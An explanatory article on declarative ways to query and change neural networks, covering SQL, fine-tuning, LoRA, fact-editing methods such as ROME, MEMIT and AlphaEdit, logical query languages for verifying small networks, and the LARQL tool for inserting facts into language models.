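# Declarative languages for specifying and changing how neural networks behave

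## What a declarative interface is, and how models are changed without one

A declarative interface lets a person state the result they want and leaves software to work out the steps. Databases have had one since the 1970s in SQL, the standard language for querying tables of data. The idea is newer and much less settled for neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. A neural network computes with numbers called weights, 175 billion of them in the language model GPT-3. An automatic training process sets the weights, and nobody can simply read off from them what the network will do. To change a network's behavior, people usually reword the text they give it, train it further on examples, or intervene in its internals. A declarative interface would let them write a statement instead (a query, a rule, a constraint or a plain description) and have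 a compiler turn it into the change. A compiler here means any software or model that does this.

### A query and a loop

SQL began at IBM under the name SEQUEL. In 1974 Chamberlin and Boyce, in *SEQUEL*, introduced it with the example of a department store whose table EMP has one row for each employee. This query finds the names of everyone in the toy department:

```
SELECT NAME
FROM EMP
WHERE DEPT = 'TOY'
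```

Without such a language, a programmer would write a loop:

```
names = empty set
for each row in EMP:
    if row.DEPT equals 'TOY':
        add row.NAME to names
```

The loop and the query produce the same names. The query specifies only which names belong in the answer, while the loop also specifies how to find them (start at the top, read every row, test each one).

A database supplies the four things that make this possible. First, the words EMP, NAME and DEPT refer to parts of the database that somebody has labelled. Second, the condition has a fixed meaning, so DEPT = 'TOY' is either true or false for any row, whoever runs the query. Rules also cover awkward cases such as duplicates. If two people in the toy department share a name, the query returns it once, whereas a query for the average salary counts equal salaries separately. Third, a planner picks the steps. Fourth, anybody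 can check the result by going through the table row by row, as the loop does.

*Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* (Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues, 1979) describes the planner in System R, IBM's experimental database. For each way of reaching the rows, the planner estimates the number of disk pages to read, adds a weighted count of the rows that come back, and chooses the option with the lowest total. Suppose that EMP holds 10,000 employees from 50 departments on 200 pages, with a 20-page index on DEPT. Reading the whole table takes 200 page reads. The planner estimates that one row in 50 will match, so if employees of the same department are stored together on disk, using the index takes (20 + 200)/50, or about 4 page reads. If they are scattered and the table does not fit in memory, it takes (20 + 10,000)/50, or about 200, and the index gains nothing.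 The person who wrote the query doesn't see these calculations and doesn't need to, because every plan returns the same rows.

### What a network has in place of tables

A database user can ask what Anne's salary is, how many people earn less than Anne, or whether any two salaries are equal. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, point out that people normally question a network in only one way, by supplying an input and collecting the output. Richer questions are hard to answer, partly because of what is inside a network.

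A network consists of simple units called neurons, usually in layers, with connections from one layer to the next. Each connection carries a weight, and each neuron has one further number of its own, the bias. In the plain type of network that Grohe and colleagues analyse, a neuron *u* inside the network that receives values from neurons $v_1, v_2, \dots$ computes

$$F_u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_i w_i F_{v_i}(x)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

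A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds the products and a bias, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With incoming values 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1, the total is −1, so the neuron passes on zero. The number a neuron passes on is called its activation. Activations are computed anew for each input, while the weights stay the same. Language models have more complicated layers, but the same distinction applies. They take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each token that might come next.

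That description contains names only for inputs, outputs, neurons and connections. A network has no column headed "politeness" and no row for the capital of France. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) observe in *Specifications* that even someone who has every weight of a model will struggle to find the cause of a wrong answer. To refer to concepts, an interface must therefore first find them, for instance as features, which are directions or units inside the network that respond to something people can name. It must then show that the name fits, a problem that database users don't have with DEPT.

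Fixed meaning is available for some properties. Grohe and colleagues write the requirement that a network be robust around an input *a* as

$$\forall x\,\big(d(x,a) < \varepsilon \Rightarrow |F(x) - F(a)| < \delta\big),$$

in words, that every input close to *a* must give an output close to the output for *a*. Most of what people want from a language model has no such formula. They want it to be honest, or to avoid giving medical advice, and they write this down in prose. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three strong models of the time the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, together with a scenario and a response, and asked whether the response complied. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which chance scores 0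 and unanimity scores 1, came to 0.42. The scenarios forced a choice between two values, so this was a hard test and everyday requests would probably produce more agreement. Still, two database systems that agreed on 70% of the hard queries would count as broken.

Training comes closest to a planner. Its central algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly runs the network on some examples, scores the error with a formula called the loss, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, a network with a single weight, *w* = 2, multiplies its input by that weight. Given the input 3, it outputs 6, but the right output is 9. With squared error as the loss, the slope with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. Subtracting 0.01 times that slope moves *w* to 2.18 and the output to 6.54, which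 is closer to 9. The same procedure trains language models, which have billions of weights. Their loss is low when they give a high probability to the actual next token.

Users of gradient descent don't specify the weights, just as users of System R don't specify how to execute a query. But a database planner chooses among plans that all return the same answer, whereas two training runs can produce networks that agree on every training example and disagree on other inputs. The choice of training procedure therefore affects which network the user gets as well as how long training takes.

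The remaining part is checking. Stoica and colleagues separate a description of what a task should do from a description of how to verify its output. For "solve $x^3 - x = 0$" the two coincide, because anyone can put the solution back into the equation. A statement about behaviour covers an open-ended range of inputs, which a test can only sample. Running the model several times to see whether it is consistent does not help much either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on underspecified versions of MBPP, a set of short programming problems. For between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version, all ten programs a model wrote behaved identically. On those tasks the model had settled on one reading, and the user got no hint that there were others.

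Engineers built declarative systems for machine learning well before anyone had answers to these problems, by declaring everything around gradient descent. In *Overton*, Ré, Niu and colleagues (2019) at Apple had engineers write a schema listing the inputs and the tasks, "what the model computes but not how", and supply a file of training data. Overton compiled the two into a network, searched for a suitable architecture, and cut errors by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 compared with earlier production systems. In *Ludwig*, a toolbox that started at Uber, Molino, Dudin and Miryala (2019) reduced the declaration to typed inputs and outputs, so declaring an image input and a category output gives an image classifier. They compared their approach to database query planning. A small language from 2022, gft (for "general fine-tuning"), specifies the job in one line, with a formula such as `classify: label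 ~ text`, which means "learn to predict the label column from the text column". Version 0.15 of Ludwig extends the approach to language models, and its configuration files can declare reinforcement learning and several kinds of adapter. In all three systems, the user declares data, tasks and pipelines, but the model still learns its behaviour from examples. Users who want a review classifier to stop mistaking sarcasm for praise cannot write that as an instruction, so they have to find sarcastic reviews and label them. Overton engineers' daily work consisted largely of such corrections.

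### Changing a model by hand

Prompting is the most common way to change what a language model does. The user adds instructions, examples or background to the model's input. This leaves the weights unchanged but changes the activations, and through them the output, for as long as the added text remains in the input. A prompt looks declarative, since it can simply describe the desired result, but natural language leaves gaps that the model fills on its own. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, leaves out some of the details, and receives the flight time from Venice to Paris in Europe. Wording also matters, even when the meaning stays the same. The phrasing of a request and the order of its examples made a large difference in GPT-3, and according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models remain sensitive to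 phrasing, output format and available tools.

Steering changes activations directly while the model runs, instead of changing the text. In its simplest form, software replaces the activation vector *h* at some layer with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction that corresponds to a concept and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. The weights again stay unchanged, and the effect ends when the software stops intervening. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) shows how much can depend on a few activations, although its experiment overwrote values instead of adding a direction. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name, and then restored a single activation vector to its undisturbed value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer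 by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. It takes a finished model and continues gradient descent on new material, either examples of good responses or rewards for the model's own attempts. With examples, the training looks for weights Φ that maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

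the log-probability of each token in each desired response *y*, given the request *x* and the tokens before it. The change can land anywhere in the network, and this makes fine-tuning powerful and its results hard to inspect. It is also expensive to store, since every fine-tuned version of GPT-3 is a separate file of 350 gigabytes.

To avoid this, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_0$, their version computes

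$$h = W_0 x + BAx,$$

in which *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and as many columns, it contains about 151 million numbers; with an inner width, or rank, of 4, *B* and *A* together contain 98,304. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. On GPT-3 this shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The quality held up. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the small model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trainable numbers, against 86.4 in earlier published results for fine-tuning all 125 million. The pair of matrices is a LoRA adapter, and users can swap one for another or add it into $W_0$ permanently, in which case the model runs at its old speed. None of this alters what the user has to provide, which is still training data.

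Model editing aims at a single fact or behaviour and changes chosen weights to suit. In the method that Meng and colleagues call ROME, the user supplies a subject, a relation and a new object: the Space Needle, is located in, Paris. ROME treats one matrix *W* in a middle layer as a lookup table that receives a key vector for the subject and returns a value vector with facts about it. It first runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations to get the key $k_*$. Then it searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris", with a penalty if the model's idea of what the Space Needle is drifts along the way. Finally it sets

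$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},$$

where *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and Λ is a vector scaled so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Among all the changes that store the new pair, this one disturbs the other stored pairs least. The addition is a column times a row, the same shape as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, though a formula delivers it in place of a training run. It lands in one matrix, but the model uses that matrix for every input it processes, and side effects can spread from there. Of the usual methods this is the nearest to a declarative interface. The triple is short and structured, and software does the rest. What it lacks is an agreed scope: nothing in it settles whether the Space Needle is now also in France.

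### Precision, feedback speed and expressiveness

Precision is how far a change does what the user stated, in all the cases they meant and in no others. For edits to facts the field has standard measures, which Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, set out as averages over different sets of prompts. Write *f* for the original model, *f′* for the changed one, *E* for the prompts in the statement with their intended answers, *N*(*E*) for rephrasings of them and *O*(*E*) for unrelated prompts. Then

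- success on the stated case is the share of pairs (*x*, *y*) in *E* with *f′*(*x*) = *y*;
- success on rephrasings is the same share in *N*(*E*);
- absence of side effects, or locality, is the share of *x* in *O*(*E*) with *f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

After the edit to the Space Needle, the model should answer "Paris" both to the original sentence and to "Where would a tourist go to see the Space Needle?", and it should describe the Brooklyn Bridge as it did before. Ren and colleagues add a measure called portability, which covers consequences of the edit, such as the country the Space Needle is in. These measures can be applied to behaviour in general once somebody has decided which prompts to use for each measure. For a statement like "be less formal", making that decision takes most of the effort.

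A single average would hide too much. *ALOE* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-8B, ROME succeeds on rephrasings only when its locality is 0.20 or lower. The paper's new editor keeps locality at 0.981 or higher, with a success rate on rephrasings between 0.217 and 0.472. Papers also define similarly named measures differently. In one of their tests, Meng and colleagues measure "specificity" as accuracy on an unrelated fact. The unedited GPT-2 XL scores only 24.2% on this measure, so a score of 24% after an edit may mean that nothing broke. Comparing the edited model's score with the original's avoids this confusion.

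Feedback speed is the time from writing a statement to knowing whether it had the intended effect. It includes the time to run the compiler, run the tests and judge the outputs. Prompting produces a first response in seconds, but one response gives little evidence about rephrasings or side effects, so the measurement should continue until there are results for all three parts of precision. Faster training shortens only part of this time. Hu and colleagues raised the training speed of GPT-3 from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor, but if a team then needs two days to read the outputs, faster training doesn't shorten those two days. When a statement doesn't include a way to verify the result, people usually have to judge the outputs themselves.

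Expressiveness is the range of behaviours that an interface can both state and bring about. For a query language, it is enough to measure what can be stated, because the database can deliver anything a user states. Chamberlin and Boyce could therefore point out that SEQUEL matches first-order predicate calculus, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". With neural networks, a user can state almost any behaviour in English, but the model may follow the instruction only some of the time. ROME can state only triples. To measure expressiveness, one can fix a list of target behaviours, count how many the interface can state, and then count how many of those it achieves at a given level of precision. The result depends on the list, so a comparison between two interfaces means little unless both are tested on the same one.

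## Querying a network in logic and SQL

Database researchers have designed query languages for neural networks that keep much of SQL's appeal. A query has a fixed meaning, and its answer can cover every possible input instead of a sample. So far the languages suit small networks and numerical questions. Grohe and colleagues define two of them and prove under what conditions one can express the other's queries.

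### A braking controller in three tables

Grohe, in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, a talk from 2026, uses the example of a network that controls how hard a car brakes. A version small enough to check by hand has one input, the distance to an obstacle in metres, and one output, the braking strength from 0 to 1. Between them are two hidden neurons, h1 and h2. Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2025), in *SQL4NN*, store a network as a table of neurons and a table of connections, and put the input in a third table. In that format the controller looks like this (the input neuron has no bias, so the 0 is a filler):

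```
Node            Edge                    Input
id    bias      src   dst   weight      in_id   val
in      0       in    h1     1          in      20
h1    -10       in    h2     1
h2    -30       h1    out   -0.05
out     1       h2    out    0.05
```

Two SQL statements evaluate the network at 20 metres:

```
CREATE VIEW Hidden AS
SELECT n.id, GREATEST(0, n.bias + SUM(e.weight * i.val)) AS val
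FROM Node n JOIN Edge e ON e.dst = n.id
            JOIN Input i ON i.in_id = e.src
GROUP BY n.id, n.bias;

SELECT n.id, n.bias + SUM(e.weight * h.val) AS val
FROM Node n JOIN Edge e ON e.dst = n.id
            JOIN Hidden h ON h.id = e.src
GROUP BY n.id, n.bias;
```

The first statement matches each hidden neuron with its incoming connection, multiplies the input by the connection's weight, adds the bias and applies ReLU. For h1 this gives −10 + 1 × 20 = 10. For h2 it gives −30 + 1 × 20 = −10, which ReLU turns into 0. The second statement does the same for the output neuron, but without ReLU, and gives 1 + (−0.05 × 10) + (0.05 × 0) = 0.5, so the car brakes at half strength at 20 metres.

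### A black-box and a white-box language

The white-box language, FO(SUM), is first-order logic with sums added, and it serves as an abstraction of SQL. Its variables range over the neurons, and it has access to every connection, weight and bias. Grohe and colleagues give this sample query for a network with one hidden layer, where *E* stands for the connections, *w* for weights, *b* for biases and *val* for the input value:

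$$0 < b(\text{out}) + \sum_{x:\,E(\text{in},x)} w(x,\text{out}) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w(\text{in},x)\cdot val + b(x)\big).$$

The query tests whether the output is positive. Its right-hand side is the same calculation as the SQL above, so at 20 metres the query becomes 0 < 0.5, which is true.

The black-box language is first-order logic over the real numbers, with a symbol *F* for the function that the network computes. It has no access to the neurons, but its variables range over all real numbers. One of the safety requirements in Grohe's talk, cut down to a single input, reads

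$$\forall x\,\big(x \le 10 \Rightarrow \forall y\; F(y) \le F(x)\big).$$

In words, at 10 metres or less the car brakes as hard as it ever does. Nobody could establish this by trying out distances one at a time. The same language can define an explanation for a rejected loan applicant, namely the closest application that the model would have accepted. (The query mode of DL2, a system for logical constraints, looks for inputs of this kind by numerical search.)

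Neither language can replace the other in general. Only a white-box query can test whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons, or list the neurons whose removal would barely change the output. Networks of very different sizes can compute the same *F*, so a black-box query can't distinguish them. Even among queries whose answers depend only on *F*, which Grohe and colleagues call model-agnostic, each language can express some that the other can't.

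One such query is the integral of *F*, the area under its graph. The white-box language can compute it for any fixed number of layers, but the black-box language cannot express that the integral from 0 to 1 is zero. To prove this, Grohe and colleagues take two finite sets of points and draw a function with an upward tooth at each point of one set and a downward tooth of the same size at each point of the other. The integral is zero exactly when the two sets have the same number of points, which first-order logic over the reals is known to be unable to express.

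Conversely, the black-box language can express *F*(0) = 0 directly, but the white-box language can't express it for networks of unknown depth. Grohe (2026), the paper that accompanies the talk, explains why. A white-box formula can express only local properties of the graph, and stretching a connection into a long chain of neurons with weight 1 doesn't change *F*. Without a limit on depth, the white-box language can therefore express only trivial model-agnostic queries, which have the same answer for every network.

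### When SQL can verify a network

Once the depth is fixed, the white-box language can do much more. The main theorem of Grohe and colleagues covers ReLU networks with a given number of inputs, a given number of layers and one output. For every yes-or-no query ψ in the linear part of the black-box language, there is a white-box query φ such that, for every such network *N*,

$$\psi \text{ is true of } F^N \iff \varphi \text{ is true of } N.$$

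The same φ works for any layer widths and any weights. "Linear" means that ψ may multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable, so $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 7$ is allowed and $5x_1x_2 - 3$ is not. This rules out Euclidean distance between inputs but allows a sum of absolute differences. ReLU matters because it makes *F* piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many regions and *F* is a linear formula within each one.

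The proof has to replace variables that range over infinitely many real numbers with variables that range over a few neurons. It does this by dividing the space into cells so that each condition of the query is either true throughout a cell or false throughout it. In the braking network, a hidden neuron switches on where its total crosses zero, at −bias/weight. This happens at 10 metres for h1 and 30 metres for h2, and the slope of *F* changes only at those two points. The two neurons can therefore represent the two points, which divide the input into five cells: below 10, exactly 10, between 10 and 30, exactly 30, and above 30.

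An SQL query can verify that the braking strength is never negative by checking only the values at the bends, 1 and 0, and the slopes of the two outer pieces, both 0. Checking whether the strength is always at least 0.5 requires an additional cut at 20 metres, where *F* crosses 0.5. The condition is false in every cell beyond that cut.

A query with several variables needs cells in several dimensions. The proof arranges them in stacks, each above a cell with one dimension fewer, and marks the cells where the conditions hold. Then it removes the variables one by one. If the variable is bound by "there exists", the proof marks the cell below a stack when at least one cell in the stack is marked. If it is bound by "for all", every cell in the stack must be marked. The query is true if the single cell left at the end is marked. Grohe and colleagues show that sums and comparisons over neurons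 are enough for every step.

For a fixed φ, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This guarantee is limited because φ itself depends on the number of inputs and layers. A layer of 100 neurons can divide a three-dimensional input space into as many as 166,751 regions, and a ten-dimensional one into about 19 trillion.

*Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) adds recursion to the white-box language, so that one query can evaluate networks of any depth. The paper also proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of unlimited depth ever outputs anything but zero, even if it has only one input and one output. In the proof, the binary digits of the input encode a candidate solution to a logic puzzle, and the network checks it. The part of the recursive language that is guaranteed to run in polynomial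 time therefore cannot express this question unless P = NP.

*ExplAIner* (2026) introduces a language for explaining models whose inputs are all yes-or-no. Each fixed query needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that satisfy a formula. A single call can still take a long time, but decades of engineering have gone into making SAT solvers fast.

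### What people have run

Gerarts and colleagues distinguish evaluation, verification and white-box queries, and demonstrated all three on a laptop with DuckDB, an ordinary database system.

Evaluation queries compute a network's outputs for given inputs. The team loaded a standard example network for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and used SQL to classify digits that users drew, at interactive speed. They wrote a recursive SQL query for networks of unknown depth, and it ran faster than five separate views on a network of depth 5. Mapping which pixels mattered took more computation, because it requires setting each of the 784 pixels to zero in turn and evaluating the network again. A single SQL query for this was too slow for a live demonstration, so a Python program ran the 784 evaluations separately.

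Verification queries cover inputs that nobody has tried. For these queries, the team used a network that approximates a sine wave, recovered its bends and slopes in SQL, and computed its integral over one period, which is zero for a sine wave. They present this as confirming the theorem in practice. But the network had one input and one hidden layer, so its cells were points and intervals on a line, and the demonstration shows little about how the general construction would perform.

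White-box queries inspect the network's structure. One of them looks for neurons that might be safe to remove because all their incoming weights are close to zero. In slightly different SQL from the original, it is

```
SELECT dst FROM Edge
GROUP BY dst HAVING MAX(ABS(weight)) < 0.1;
```

On the braking network, this query returns the output neuron, whose incoming weights are −0.05 and 0.05. Yet without those two connections, the car would brake at full strength at every distance. The weights are small only because the values they multiply are in the tens. The query correctly finds a neuron with small weights, but small weights are a poor test of whether a neuron matters.

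Paul, Quadir and colleagues, in *Inspecting Neural Networks with Queries*, a 2026 prototype from the University of Houston, apply SQL while a network is still training. Copying all the weights into a database at every step would take longer than the training, so they leave the weights out. They store the biases, the predictions and, for each neuron and data point, a single bit that records whether the neuron fired. An analyst can then write a new SQL query instead of new monitoring code, for instance to find the neurons that fire most often when the network makes a mistake. The team measured how long the transfer to the database took on three public datasets:

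| Dataset | Rows | Training (s) | Transfer (s) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD (network traffic) | 494,021 | 1,329.0 | 208.0 | 16% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 100.0 | 22.0 | 22% |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 768 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 22% |

These figures exclude the time to run the queries, but they suggest that the monitoring overhead is acceptable for small classifiers with two output classes, the only kind the prototype supports.

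The meaning of the query results is less certain. On Adult Income, Paul and colleagues report that more than 91% of the 224 hidden neurons "oscillated", and they read this as a sign that training had not settled. Their query for oscillation counts how often a neuron switches between firing and not firing from one step to the next, but it sets no threshold for calculating a percentage of oscillating neurons. The 91% probably comes from another of their queries, which labels a neuron "oscillating" if it fires on between 10% and 90% of the data points at a single step. In that query's results, the group with the most inactive neurons has 8.93% of them, which leaves 91.07%. But useful neurons also fire on some inputs and not on others, so this label does not show that training had not settled. The team also acknowledges that it has not yet tested whether acting on such signals improves training.

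### Larger models, and changes

SQL can also evaluate language models. In *Accessible and Portable LLM Inference by Compiling Computational Graphs into SQL*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a compiler that turns models of the Llama 3 family into SQL queries, replacing matrix multiplication with joins and sums. A database can fetch weights from disk as needed, which helps on machines with little memory. On such machines, the queries generated text up to 30 times as fast as other software that runs without graphics processors.

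The verification theorem does not cover language models, because they multiply activations by one another and apply exponentials, so the functions they compute are not piecewise linear. Grohe and colleagues leave such models to future research. Even if the theorem did cover them, users could verify only requirements that have a formula, which honesty does not. The braking requirement has one because distance and braking strength are the network's own input and output.

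These languages also only read a network, unlike LARQL, whose SQL-like statements edit facts in a language model. A user could still edit the network by running an ordinary SQL update on the tables. For example, to make the car start easing off the brakes at 15 metres instead of 10, the user might simply change the bias of h1 from −10 to −15. This moves the bend to 15 metres, but from 30 metres onwards the output is now 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.25, so the car brakes at quarter strength on an empty road. To prevent this, the user must also change the two outgoing weights to −1/15 and 1/15. A verification query would catch the mistake, but the user would still have to work out the new weights.

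## Editing facts in weights with SQL-like statements: LARQL

LARQL lets people add a fact to a language model with an INSERT statement, like adding a row to a table. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, released *LARQL* as open-source software in 2026 under the slogan "The model IS the database". Unlike the query languages of Grohe and colleagues, it handles language models with billions of weights, and it runs on a laptop. It is good at storing, sharing and undoing edits, but there is much weaker evidence that an edit changes what the user intended and nothing else.

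### From weights to an index

Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has two parts. Attention moves information between the tokens of the input, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. At that point the token's state is a vector *x*, which has 2,560 numbers in Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model that Hay uses in most demonstrations. The feed-forward part computes

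$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\,d_i,$$

where *i* runs over 10,240 hidden units in each layer. The gate vector $g_i$ determines which states make a unit fire, since σ is close to zero for clearly negative numbers. The up vector $u_i$ adjusts the strength, and the down vector $d_i$ is what the unit adds to the token's state. Each unit therefore looks a little like a row in a table, with $g_i$ as its key and $d_i$ as its value.

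Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked annotators to look for patterns in the texts that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, mostly particular words in the lower layers and topics in the upper ones. But a layer's output is usually a blend of many rows. A typical input activated hundreds of units per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single unit.

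LARQL copies the weights into a directory called a vindex (short for "vector index"). The gate vectors become a search index, which queries use to find the units whose gate vectors best match a given vector. The down vectors provide labels, because each one makes some words more likely. LARQL calls every unit a feature, whether or not it responds to anything people can name. According to *LLMs Are Databases* (2026), a summary of one of Hay's videos, separate tests have confirmed the labels of 1,785 features in Gemma 3 4B. That is roughly 0.5% of the model's features, which number about 348,000.

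The main statements are these:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| DESCRIBE | Lists the relations and targets that the index associates with an entity |
| SELECT | Filters features by entity, relation, layer or similarity |
| INFER | Runs the model on a prompt and returns the most probable next tokens |
| INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE | Change facts in a patch that lies over the read-only index |
| SAVE, APPLY and REMOVE PATCH | Store a set of edits in a file, switch it on, switch it off |
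| COMPILE | Writes the edits into a new index or an ordinary model file |

For example, `DESCRIBE "France"` returns Paris as the capital, French as the language, Europe as the continent and Spain as a neighbour, each with a score and a layer. The query takes 33 milliseconds and doesn't run the whole model. According to the project's README file, DESCRIBE gives noisy results for models with 4-bit weights, such as GPT-OSS, and INFER is the better choice for them.

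DESCRIBE and INFER can disagree even when the index is good, because DESCRIBE covers only the feed-forward part of the network. Hay acknowledges this in the video: "One feature can't tell you what the capital of France is." Another statement, TRACE, tracks an answer through the layers. For "The capital of France is", Paris ranks 50th after layer 22, tenth after layer 23 and first after layer 24, where its probability reaches 71%. In layer 24, attention raises the score of Paris by 105.7 and the feed-forward part raises it by 24.4, so most of the increase that puts Paris first comes from attention, which the index leaves out.

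### Following one INSERT

Hay's standard example gives the mythical island of Atlantis a capital:

```
INSERT INTO EDGES (entity, relation, target)
VALUES ("Atlantis", "capital-of", "Poseidon");
```

As *LLMs Are Databases* describes it, LARQL then takes these steps:

1. It turns the triple into a prompt, runs the model on it and records the token's state at layer 26.
2. It builds a gate vector from the direction of that state, so that a feature with this gate will fire when the model reaches a similar state again.
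3. It builds a down vector that points towards "Poseidon".
4. It installs the vectors in a free feature slot and scales them with a routine called the balancer.

The balancer is necessary because the model's state at the end of "The capital of Atlantis is" resembles its state at the end of "The capital of France is". Suppose the two states have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9 (an invented figure). The new gate then gives the France prompt 90% of the score it gives the Atlantis prompt, so the feature also makes the model more likely to answer "Poseidon" for France. The balancer searches for a feature strength at which the model answers "Poseidon" for Atlantis and still answers "Paris" for France.

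At first the edit exists only in a patch. COMPILE makes it permanent and can export the result in standard formats, so other software can run the edited model without LARQL. According to the README, COMPILE rewrites only the affected columns of the down matrix, which has one column per feature, but according to the video, it writes the gate vectors too. The difference matters because a feature that kept its old gate would fire on its old triggers, and a column that now points to Poseidon would affect the wrong prompts. According to the video summary, COMPILE uses an established editing method called MEMIT. MEMIT avoids the problem by leaving the gates alone and fitting the down matrix to the activations they already produce.

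Users can also declare a whole model in a build file called a Vindexfile. A shortened example looks like this:

```
FROM gemma-3-4b-it-vindex
PATCH ./patches/company-facts.vlp
INSERT ("Acme Corp", "headquarters", "London")
EXPOSE browse inference
```

The first line names a base model, and the second adds a file of saved edits. The third adds one more fact, and the last determines which operations the result supports. Running `larql build` produces the model. Docker builds a program's environment from a similar list. A team can review such a file, keep old versions of it and rebuild the same model later. However, the README's sample file has no line for tests, so it doesn't specify what the finished model should answer.

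### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

LARQL draws on methods that researchers developed to edit facts by formula. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, stores a value $v_*$ under a key $k_*$ in one matrix *W*, which is a layer's down matrix. The key is the whole list of activations that the layer's units produce for a subject. With the vector Λ from the earlier formula written out, the update is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

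The numerator is the difference between the value the user wants and the value the matrix currently returns. The denominator scales the change so that $k_*$ receives exactly that difference. Any other key *k* receives a fraction of the same change, which depends on *C*, the summary of keys from Wikipedia text:

$$\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}.$$

An edit has side effects because other keys receive this fraction of the change. Suppose keys have only two numbers, with $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $k = (1, 0)$. If *C* treats both directions alike, $k$ receives half of the change. If the first direction is common in Wikipedia and *C* gives it a weight of 100, against 1 for the second, the fraction falls to 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. ROME therefore disturbs keys less when they resemble the text in its sample.

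MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stores many facts at once. It collects the new keys as the columns of a matrix *K* and the missing parts of their values as the columns of *R*, and adds

$$\Delta = R K^{\top}(C + K K^{\top})^{-1}$$

to the weights, with the work spread over several layers. Here *C* carries an extra factor that sets how much the old keys count against the new ones. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts. On questions about similar subjects, the share on which the true answer beat the inserted one fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

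*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent such losses. It multiplies each change Δ by a projection *P* before adding it to the weight matrix. The projection removes every component of the change that acts on a set of keys to preserve. If $K_0$ is the matrix of those keys, then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, and the weight matrix returns the same values for them as before. In practice the equation holds approximately, because AlphaEdit ignores directions in which the preserved keys barely vary. Adding the projection to existing editors improved their results by 36.7% on average.

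The weak point is the choice of keys to preserve. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Moir* that editing damages mathematical reasoning and programming while encyclopedic recall stays intact. A test consisting only of factual questions can therefore miss the worst side effects. They trace the damage to reference texts that don't represent how a model works after later training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. The toy calculation shows how this could happen. If mathematics uses a direction that rarely occurs in Wikipedia, *C* gives that direction little weight, so the edit affects it too.

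### What the project measured

The README reports that changing a feature in memory took 617 nanoseconds and searching a layer's gates took 0.008 milliseconds. These figures probably come from a small test index, because the same table lists a time for saving 8 MB of gate vectors, while Gemma 3 4B's take up 3.3 GB. Elsewhere, the README gives a search time of 2.78 milliseconds per layer at Gemma's size. Compilation took between 1.84 and 2.41 milliseconds.

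A user waits longer, since INSERT has to run the model once and a check has to run it again. INFER takes about half a second on an Apple laptop's processor, so the first answer arrives within seconds. A proper check with 200 rephrasings and unrelated prompts would take less than two minutes, but the README doesn't report one.

A patch for one fact takes about 10 KB, roughly the size of a single vector of 2,560 numbers at four bytes each. A patch for a thousand facts takes about 10 MB, compared with 8 GB for the whole model.

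In one demonstration, Hay inserted ten facts, compiled them and retrieved all ten. This is encouraging, but an editor that works for only 75% of facts would pass a ten-fact test like this about once in 18 tries. The README gives no results for rephrasings or side effects in this demonstration.

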